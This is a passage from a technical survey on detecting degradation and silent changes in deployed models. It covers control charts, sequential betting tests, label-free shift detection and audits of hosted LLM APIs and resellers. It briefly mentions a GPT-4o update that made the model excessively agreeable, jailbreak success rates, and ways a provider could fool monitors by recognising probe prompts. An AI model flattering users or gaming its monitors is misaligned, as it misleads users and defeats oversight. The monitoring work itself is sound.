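If the attack success rate rose by one standard error, from 8% to 9.2%, the Shewhart chart would take an average of 44 weeks to detect the increase, and the CUSUM chart would take about ten. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster at detecting large jumps, so factories often run both.

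For a given chart and sample size, a shorter delay means more false alarms. Lowering the CUSUM's limit from five standard errors to four would cut the delay for a one-standard-error shift from 10.4 weeks to 8.4, but false alarms would come every 168 weeks instead of every 465. Tightening the Shewhart limits from three standard errors to two would cut the delay from 44 weeks to about six, but false alarms would come every 22 weeks.

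More data can shorten the delay without adding false alarms. With 2,000 attacks a week, the standard error would halve, so a rise to 9.2% would be a shift of two standard errors and the CUSUM would detect it in four weeks. After a repair, an operator can also shorten the delay by starting the CUSUM at half its limit instead of at zero. If the repair has failed and left a shift of one standard error, this head start cuts the average delay from 10.4 samples to 6.35. When there is no shift, it reduces the average time to a false alarm only from 465 samples to 430.

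With the textbook's settings, the CUSUM would have raised an alarm for the chatbot in week four. The slower settings in the worked example suit an operator who tolerates a rise of two points, because with them the sum tends to grow only when the true rate is above 10%. If the rate stayed at 8%, the chart would raise a false alarm less than once in 100,000 weeks. But if the rate settled at exactly 10%, which the operator still tolerates, the chart would raise one about every 24 weeks. An operator who wants few false alarms at *every* tolerable rate needs a different kind of test.

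### The cost of repeated looking

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once. Over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 93\%.$$

With a Bonferroni correction, the operator would run each test at about the 0.1% level. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it makes small rises harder to detect, and the operator has to fix the number of tests in advance.

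Tests on overlapping windows are not independent. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that when a sliding window moves forward by one input, the next test reuses almost all the same data, so if the last test raised no alarm, the next one probably won't either. The actual false alarm rate is then far below the usual limit, by orders of magnitude in their simulations. As a result, the detector misses shifts it could have caught if it had raised false alarms as often as the operator was willing to accept.

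According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), the popular drift detectors DDM and HDDM, which track a model's errors, don't guarantee a limit on false alarms under continuous monitoring. ADWIN, another popular detector, adjusts the length of its window and limits false alarms within one window, but it implicitly runs more tests as the data stream grows. The paper proposes a calibration monitor that keeps the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a set level.

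Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the effect of repeated checking with simulated yes-or-no outcomes, 60% of them "yes". They computed a lower bound that should exceed the true "yes" rate only 10% of the time. The standard bound met that target when they checked it once. When they recomputed it after each new outcome, the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true rate at least once soon passed 10%. A bound designed for continuous checking kept that share within the 10% limit.

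### A sequential test for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas built their monitor on bounds of this kind. Let $R_0$ be the model's risk on the baseline distribution, $\bar R_t$ its average risk over the first $t$ inputs after release, and $\tau$ the tolerance. The two hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \bar R_t\le R_0+\tau\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad H_1:\ \bar R_t>R_0+\tau\ \text{ for some } t.$$

A benign shift satisfies $H_0$, however different the new inputs look.

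The operator knows neither risk exactly. From a labeled sample taken before deployment, the method computes an upper bound $U$ that is at least $R_0$ with probability $1-\delta/2$. As correct answers arrive for live inputs, it updates a lower bound $L_t$ on $\bar R_t$. The probability that $L_t$ is *ever* too high is at most $\delta/2$. The method raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U+\tau.$$

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, no matter how often the operator checks.

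One way to construct $L_t$ is through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model's error rate is above 10%. Each error multiplies the gambler's money by 2.8, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair game like this to one in 20.

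If the true error rate is 30%, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 20 predictions, and the method rejects 10% as a possible error rate. The method plays the same game against every candidate rate and discards those against which the gambler reaches $20. The lowest remaining rate is the lower bound. The betting bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas use assumes that the risk is constant. When the risk drifts, they use another bound that only requires the inputs to be independent.

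The method also requires a bounded loss, because otherwise a single enormous loss could dominate the average. Attack success is bounded, with a loss of 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, so the test also works for active monitoring.

The test would not raise an alarm over the six weeks of attacks on the chatbot. The average success rate for the period is 10.8%, and even an ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound, calculated once, would be about 9.9%, below the 10% that a two-point tolerance allows. The six weeks are overwhelming evidence that the rate has risen from 8%, but fairly weak evidence that it has risen by more than two points.

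Uncertainty about the baseline can keep the test from detecting real degradation. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labeled baseline inputs, which put $U$ about 2.5 points above the estimated risk, and they tolerated a rise of five points. If the baseline estimate is accurate, a lasting rise of six points counts as degradation, but the test might never detect it because $L_t$ has to exceed the baseline by about 7.5 points. Labeling four times as many baseline inputs would roughly halve the 2.5-point margin.

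Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a small network they had trained on clean MNIST digit images. They fed it clean or corrupted images in batches of 50 and tested for a rise of 10% in the error rate. Over 50 runs with each type of image, only translation, which shifts and distorts the digit, was consistently harmful. To a person, translation looks like the mildest of the corruptions, which also included motion blur and zigzag lines.

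For CIFAR-10, the model gave each picture a set of possible labels, and a set that omitted the correct label counted as an error. The sets were built to have an error rate of at most 10%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. Fog did less harm when the model gave larger sets.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a looser option than the strict guarantee against ever raising a false alarm. The operator starts a new test at every input and raises an alarm when any test detects degradation. If the model hasn't degraded, the average number of inputs before a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$. This option helps when a model degrades after a long good period, because the newest tests' averages exclude the earlier successes. But false alarms will eventually occur, and computation grows with the square of the number of inputs.

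### A sequential test without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test for operators who don't receive correct answers. The method trains a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. These estimates can be poor, so the method uses them only to separate inputs with high errors from the rest.

The method uses labeled data to choose two cut-offs, one for what counts as a high error and one for the second model's estimate. It looks for the pair that catches the most high-error inputs while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. After release, it tracks the share of inputs that the second model flags.

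Suppose the second model flags 10% of inputs at baseline, 8% correctly and 2% falsely. If it later flags 18%, and false flags still make up at most 2% of inputs, then at least 16% of inputs have high errors, compared with the 8% correctly flagged at baseline. The real test also subtracts margins for sampling error. Its false alarm guarantee depends on false flags never becoming more common than at baseline. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held only about half the time, though the increase was often less than one percentage point.

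Amoukou and colleagues first tested the method on four tabular datasets, including house prices and credit applications. They removed parts of the training data and put them back during simulated deployment. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the estimated errors were put directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, it detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

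That comparison is less clear than it looks, because harm was defined differently for each method. Of 7,273 shifts, 2,971 counted as harmful for the new method, which tests for an increase in high errors, and 1,218 for the other, which tests for an increase in average error.

A test on US census data compared both methods, counting any increase in error as a harmful shift. Models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted incomes in other states and years. The new method detected 48% of harmful shifts, while the other detected 1%. Only 1.9% of the new method's alarms were false, and its average alarm came about 430 inputs after the shift. Many of the missed shifts may have been small, since even a slight increase in error counted as harmful.

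Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron, the disagreement test, on health survey data. With the largest samples, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised an alarm on 1,126 of 1,700 samples that contained no shift, each with 100 inputs. A significance test should not raise false alarms this often, so the set-up may be partly responsible.

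Like any monitor that uses only inputs, the method can't detect pure concept drift.

### WATCH and weighted martingales

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting differently. Its method scores each new prediction and ranks that score among the scores from a labeled reference set. For a model that predicts a number, the score is the size of the prediction's error. If four of 99 reference scores are higher, the new one is in the top 5%, and its *p*-value is between 0.04 and 0.05.

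If nothing has changed, *p*-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can expect to profit by betting on them. A simple bet on low values multiplies the gambler's money by $1.5-p$. While nothing has changed, this bet is fair, so the gambler's running total is what mathematicians call a martingale. If the method raises an alarm when the total reaches 100 times the starting money, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. If the errors grow and the *p*-values stay around 0.2, the money grows by a factor of 1.3 each time and passes that threshold after 18 predictions. The actual method splits the money among several bets.

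An unweighted martingale of this kind raises alarms for benign shifts too. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a hospital whose patients become younger. Sepsis is easier to predict in young patients, so nobody needs to intervene. WATCH estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and weights young patients in the reference set more heavily. If the reweighted reference matches the new predictions, the gambler can't profit and WATCH raises no alarm.

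A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and reweighting begins when it detects a change. This martingale also helps identify the cause of an alarm. If both martingales have grown large, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the main one has, the probable cause is concept drift. Real shifts can combine large input changes with concept drift, which would make this diagnosis less reliable.

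WATCH tests the hypothesis that the correct answers still depend on the inputs in exactly the same way and that the estimated weights are right, with no tolerance for small departures. An alarm may therefore mean that the weights are poor. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when simple logistic regression estimated the weights badly, but adapted to the same shift when a neural network estimated them. WATCH can also raise an alarm because the model's errors have become smaller than expected.

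The guarantee has been corrected, because the first four versions of the paper omitted a condition. Each observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the omission with the help of Claude Opus 5, a language model, and give a counterexample in which a gambler profits even though the hypothesis is true. The shifts that WATCH tests for satisfy the condition. The practical version also needs either a fresh reference set for each input or a reference set large enough to represent the true scores, so the 1% limit is only approximate with a small, fixed set.

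The unweighted martingale raised unnecessary alarms on medical spending data after a benign shift towards younger, more educated patients, but WATCH did not. WATCH also averaged fewer unnecessary alarms on corrupted MNIST digits (7.3, compared with 25.4 for the unweighted version) and on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images (12.2, compared with 34.3). However, WATCH had slightly more missed alarms on those two image sets.

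Prinster and colleagues also compared how long their approach and Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests took to detect simulated concept drift, using a tolerance of zero. The table gives the average number of inputs before an alarm. In the first two columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the last two, the target average run length is 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, 1% | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% | WATCH, run length | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length |
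|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the strict guarantee, but most of that advantage disappeared under the looser one. It still used much less computing time. A run on the medical data took 0.7 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for the other method. Neither comparison shows how WATCH would perform for an operator with a tolerance of five points, because WATCH has no setting for tolerance.

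Researchers have begun to try similar guarantees on language models. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replayed stored scores from the Qwen2.5 model on exam questions, with a 5% limit on false alarms. All 210 simulated streams with a harmful shift produced an alarm within 5,000 steps, while none of the 222 streams with a benign shift or no drift did. The researchers constructed these shifts, so live traffic may be harder to monitor.

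### Choices left to the operator

Because the tolerance depends on what errors cost, no statistical method can determine it, and the person responsible for those costs should set it. Suppose each extra percentage point of error costs a bank $20,000 a month and retraining costs $100,000. A one-point rise that lasts a year would justify retraining, but a quarter-point rise would not. The test in *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) raises an alarm when the decision in use has become inadequate by more than a tolerance. It also limits the total chance of a false alarm over a fixed schedule of reviews, if each review has enough data.

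The operator also has to choose a false alarm rate, which should be lower for an alarm that pages an engineer at night than for one that adds a line to a weekly report. A small tolerance requires more data. Showing that risk is one point above the limit takes about four times as much data as showing that it is two points above.

A test against a baseline can't show that the baseline was poor. If 40% of attacks succeeded at release and 40% succeed now, robustness hasn't degraded, and every method above will correctly raise no alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow an absolute threshold instead, such as an alarm when accuracy drops below 80%. An operator can use both kinds of test, since a model that starts at 99% accuracy could get much worse without falling below 80%.

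A new model needs a new baseline for some purposes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* replaced a Qwen2.5 model with a smaller one and tried to keep the miss rate below 10%. With settings based on the old model's scores, the miss rate rose to 16.4%, while settings based on fresh data from the new model kept it at 9.9%. But if the operator also resets the baseline for degradation at every update, a series of small losses will never trigger an alarm, even if their total is large. It is safer to keep measuring degradation against the release baseline.

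A rolling baseline has the same weakness even without updates, as a sliding reference window does for data. If the attack success rate starts at 8% and rises by 0.3 points a week, each week's expected rate is only 0.75 points above the average of the previous four weeks, well within the standard error of 1.2 points. Against the fixed baseline, the expected rate would pass the Shewhart limit in week 13.

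Watching many metrics raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking one metric repeatedly does. With 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year, the chance of at least one is 64%. A Bonferroni correction brings the overall chance back to at most 5% by allowing each metric only 0.25%. In the betting tests, each gambler then needs $400 instead of $20 to raise an alarm. Because a gambler's money grows by multiplication, reaching $400 takes only about twice as many predictions as reaching $20. An operator can instead average the 20 gamblers' money and raise an alarm when the average reaches $20, which helps if several metrics get worse together.

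Averages can hide a serious failure in a small group, just as they can hide rare attacks. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 45% for a group that supplies 2% of inputs, the overall rate rises by only 0.8 points. A separate monitor for the group would detect the jump, but it receives only one input in 50, so it takes longer to collect enough data. Each added monitor can also raise false alarms.

Amoukou and colleagues' second model can help if it has learned where the deployed model tends to do badly. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the deployed model did badly on men with blond hair. As photographs of blond men became more common, the share of flagged photographs rose and the method raised an alarm.

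The same problem affects simulated attacks. If the operator divides the 500 weekly attacks equally among ten categories, each category has 50 attacks and a standard error of 3.8 points. A three-sigma limit would be 19.5%, so the success rate for one category could double without crossing it. The operator can run more attacks in the categories where success would do the most harm, or use a CUSUM for each category and accept a longer delay.

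## Detecting changes in hosted language models

An operator who has kept a copy of the release version can test it again, but a company that rents a language model usually can't, because it uses the model through the provider's API (application programming interface). The provider can change the model without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and that the provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and a date.

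### What changes under an unchanged name

The provider may train the model further, which changes its weights. It may also quantize the model, which means storing each weight at lower numerical precision (for instance, 4 or 8 bits instead of 16) to save memory and money. It may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), adjust a safety filter, or send some requests to different servers. New chips, new software and bugs can also alter the answers, even if the weights stay the same.

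Several such changes became public in 2025. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt three times, and that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. In April, a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model kept the same label throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they were talking to.

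Providers intentionally change the model behind some names. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. Customers who want stability can often request a dated snapshot instead. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in its published safety evaluation.

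### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports the best-known early measurements, comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered these versions as separate dated snapshots, so the study measured the effects of known updates and did not have to detect unknown ones. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

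| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Told prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answered them when a jailbreak prompt was added | 78% | 31% |

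The two rows about code describe the same answers. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic judge rejected answers that contained them. A developer who fed the output straight into another program would have seen a sharp drop in performance, while someone who copied the code out of a chat window would have seen an improvement. Whether the update degraded the model depends on which outputs the user counts as failures.

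The result on primes drew the most criticism. The study's first version tested only prime numbers. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version seemed to be checking for divisors. The essay concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the study contained no evidence of lost capability. Models acquire their capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. The cheaper fine-tuning that follows affects which capabilities appear in response to a prompt.

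The figures in the table come from a revised version with equal numbers of primes and composites, and the drop remains. One probable reason is that the revised study drew from all composites in its range, whereas the essay used only composites with no factor below 30. About four in five composites in the revised study's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could recognise easy cases like these.

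Most of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to think step by step. The March version did so in an average of 638 characters, while the June version typically gave only an answer of about four characters. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. This supports the essay's distinction, but as the essay concedes, the distinction wouldn't have helped a customer whose application relied on the step-by-step prompt.

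A change, then, is any difference in how the service answers at least some prompts. Degradation also requires a loss function, a baseline and a tolerance. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures change between versions $t$ and $t+1$ as

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome for request $x$, such as an answer or a refusal. A value above zero only identifies requests that someone should inspect.

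On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, 8.2% of answers became wrong and 4.0% became right. Some changes are due to chance. On a set of opinion questions, two runs of GPT-3.5's March version differed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of its June version differed on 7.0%, compared with 27% between the two versions.

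### Log-probability tracking

Rerunning benchmarks to look for changes is expensive. One volunteer project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a much cheaper test, which needs only one token (a word or part of a word) of output per request. To choose each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the logarithms of the few highest probabilities.

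These log probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, because other customers' requests share the same batch of computation and successive requests may go to different chips. The test therefore compares averages. The tester sends the prompt "x" several times in each of two periods, asks for one token each time, and averages the log probability of every token that appears. If a token is missing from one response's list, the test substitutes the lowest value on that list. With averages $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ for token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ tokens in all, the statistic is

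$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\big|$$

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 in the first period and −0.6, −1.3 and −2.5 in the second. The gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so $S$ is 0.2. The tester then shuffles the responses, as with maximum mean discrepancy, to check whether chance could explain this result. If four of 1,000 shuffles give an $S$ of 0.2 or more, the *p*-value is 0.004.

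A single token can be enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which also affects its answers to unrelated prompts. To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, deleting between a thousandth and all of its weights, or adding random noise. They applied the benchmark to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and each test used ten responses per prompt from each version.

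The table compares log-probability tracking with repeating 100 algebra questions and with model equality testing, a method by Gao and colleagues that applies maximum mean discrepancy to samples of longer answers. The second column gives the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, which would be 50% for a useless test.

| Method | Altered model scores higher | Smallest share of deleted weights detected well | Hourly sampling for a year |
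|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 91.5% | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 87.8% | 6% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67.0% | 50% | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap in the second column, so the clearest gains are in cost and in sensitivity to small changes. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

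The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. A customer who needs a result sooner could send all ten requests at once and still spend very little.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. At the 5% level, hourly tests would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. They used a far stricter rule, comparing neighbouring windows of 24 responses and flagging a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule probably missed many changes as subtle as those in TinyChange.

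It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a change. Of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though Nebius, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly. At least one flagged change was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed.

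The method has gaps. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. A provider could also make the model more likely to stop, which would shorten its answers but might not affect the first token. A provider could hide a change by recognising the prompt "x" and sending it to the old model.

### Prompts on a knife edge

A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At a low temperature, which makes the choice less random, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. If two tokens have raw scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature $T$ is

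$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$$

Suppose an update moves the tied scores of two tokens apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities go from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, they go to 73–27. At that lower temperature, a prompt with one clear favourite would produce the same token before and after the update, so the change would go undetected. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change relative to chance variation vanishes for prompts with one top token, but grows without limit for almost any change when there is an exact tie.

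To find suitable prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. The tester later resamples these prompts and checks whether the mix of tokens has changed. On TinyChange, the method performed about as well as log-probability tracking and cost a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only text.

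### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

These comparisons with a service's past behaviour miss any fault present from the first request. If the model's weights are public, a customer can instead compare the service with an authentic copy they run themselves. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use 100 ordinary user questions so that the provider can't easily recognise the test. For each question, they collect one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy.

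Each answer gets a score based on how unexpected its tokens are to the local copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. The test then computes the share of local answers with a lower score than the service's answer:

$$r_i=\frac1m\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[s_i>s_{ij}]+U_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[s_i=s_{ij}]\Big)$$

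Here $s_i$ is the score of the service's answer to question $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the score of local answer $j$, $m$ is 100, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about ten of the 100 values should exceed 0.9. If 25 do, the service is producing words to which the authentic model would assign low probability. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far all 100 values depart from an even spread.

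Zhu and colleagues considered a provider that could send only some requests to a substitute model, and averaged the detection rate over all proportions of substituted requests from 0 to 100%. The average was between 86% and 90% for models with a hidden jailbreaking system prompt, and between 39% and 64% for 4-bit quantization, depending on the model. For 8-bit versions, it was 5% for two models and 13% for the third, little or no better than the 5% false-alarm rate.

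Model equality testing detected a difference in Llama 3.2 at two providers in at least 96% of trials, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the model themselves on another type of chip. The test also flagged a Mistral model at a third provider in every trial. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, and restoring it lowered the rate to 21%. The missing space was a real and consistent change in the output, but few customers would call it degradation.

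### Drift behind a dated name

Customers of closed models have no authentic copy, so they may turn to information from the provider. OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names between March and May 2026, keeping the prompt, account and all settings the same.

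Requests to each model name returned many different fingerprints, from 37 for one dated GPT-4o snapshot to 223 for the general name GPT-4.1. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers for any name. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a dated name doesn't identify a fixed system.

Fingerprint changes show how often the configuration changed, but the behaviour may have changed less often. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new server might have a new fingerprint but give the same answers. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change on any of 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025. One of them was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which returned 129 fingerprints in the later study. The two results are compatible because the periods differ and the 2025 alarm rule was strict. An operator who reran every robustness test whenever the fingerprint changed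 would be testing constantly.

A provider could offer a more reliable identifier by running the model in a secure hardware enclave that signs each answer together with a record of the weights and software. Without such help, outsiders have to infer changes from behaviour. Stability Monitor, the system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), does this by regularly sampling answers to a fixed set of prompts. Measured this way, the stability of the same model varied substantially from one provider to another. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret. If answers to the public prompts stay steady while answers to the secret ones shift, the provider may have adapted to the public test.

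### Resold access

Many customers buy access to various models through a relay, a company that forwards their requests. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects this by asking a model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and these favourites differ from model to model.

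The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each of five such questions from the official service. An audit then collects 50 answers to each question from the relay, 250 in total. A chi-squared test compares the counts for each question, which gives five *p*-values, and the following formula combines them:

$$T=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\Big[\pi\Big(\tfrac12-p_j\Big)\Big],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\arctan T$$

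Because the tangent grows very quickly as $p_j$ approaches zero, one informative question can outweigh several uninformative ones. For example, one *p*-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 give a combined *p*-value of 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of claimed and substituted model. In the four cases where they studied cost, the audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. If the relay sends only some requests to a substitute model, the auditor can also use the answers to estimate what share. In simulations with half the requests swapped, the typical error in this estimate was about six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000.

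The audit often rejected a relay using the right model with different settings. When the relay added an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase or in a fixed data format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. A rejection therefore shows that the relay differs from the official service, but the customer needs other evidence before accusing anyone of fraud.

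### Faults that providers have explained

Providers rarely publish the causes of a decline in a model's performance, but Anthropic has done so twice. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models.

| Cause | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
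| A faulty server setting made very unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made the routing fault much worse by sending more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Some users' messages were misrouted repeatedly because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

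Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluation results were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which could catch a routing fault.

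A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect. Suppose a provider scores 1,000 live requests with a normal error rate of 10%, and misrouting raises a request's chance of failing by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the error rate rises by 0.16 points, far less than the standard error of 0.95 points. If 16% are misrouted, it rises by 3.2 points, which would be noticeable. Change tests that send only a few probes have the same weakness. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, there is about an 82% chance that 24 hourly probes all reach healthy servers.

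The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers three changes in March and April 2026. It doesn't give the share of requests affected.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
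| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments masked it |
| A system prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of tests found no loss, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic told users about the first change in the product, so it wasn't silent. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public one. Customers noticed the problems first. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. This was passive monitoring by a user. The symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later explanation, although that explanation does not establish that all of Laurenzo's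 claims are correct.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so a customer who had probed the API every hour would have detected nothing while Claude Code got worse. Tests for such changes have to go through the product that people use, including its system prompt and its handling of long sessions.

### From a detected change to a robustness test

An alarm from any of these tests means that the outputs have changed, possibly for the better. GPT-4's June 2023 update would have triggered one, yet the share of sensitive questions it answered under the jailbreak prompt fell from 78% to 31%. This result comes from one widely shared prompt tried on 100 questions, so OpenAI may have trained against that prompt in particular, and other attacks might have become easier. A test that samples one token after the letter "x" can't distinguish these possibilities.

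A detected change is therefore a reason to rerun the perturbation tests and simulated attacks, since only their results can show degradation. At 0.86 flagged changes per endpoint per year, a customer could afford to rerun even an expensive set of attacks after each one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers automate part of the process with a gate that checks each update against fixed safety and performance standards and blocks the adoption of any update that fails. A gate works only if the customer can postpone the update, for example by staying on a dated snapshot.

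The customer also needs a baseline from before the change, so it should store the results of its perturbation tests and attacks when it adopts the model, along with the prompts, settings and number of attempts. For attacks invented later, the customer can get a baseline only if the provider keeps the old snapshot available alongside the new one for a while, as OpenAI did in 2023.

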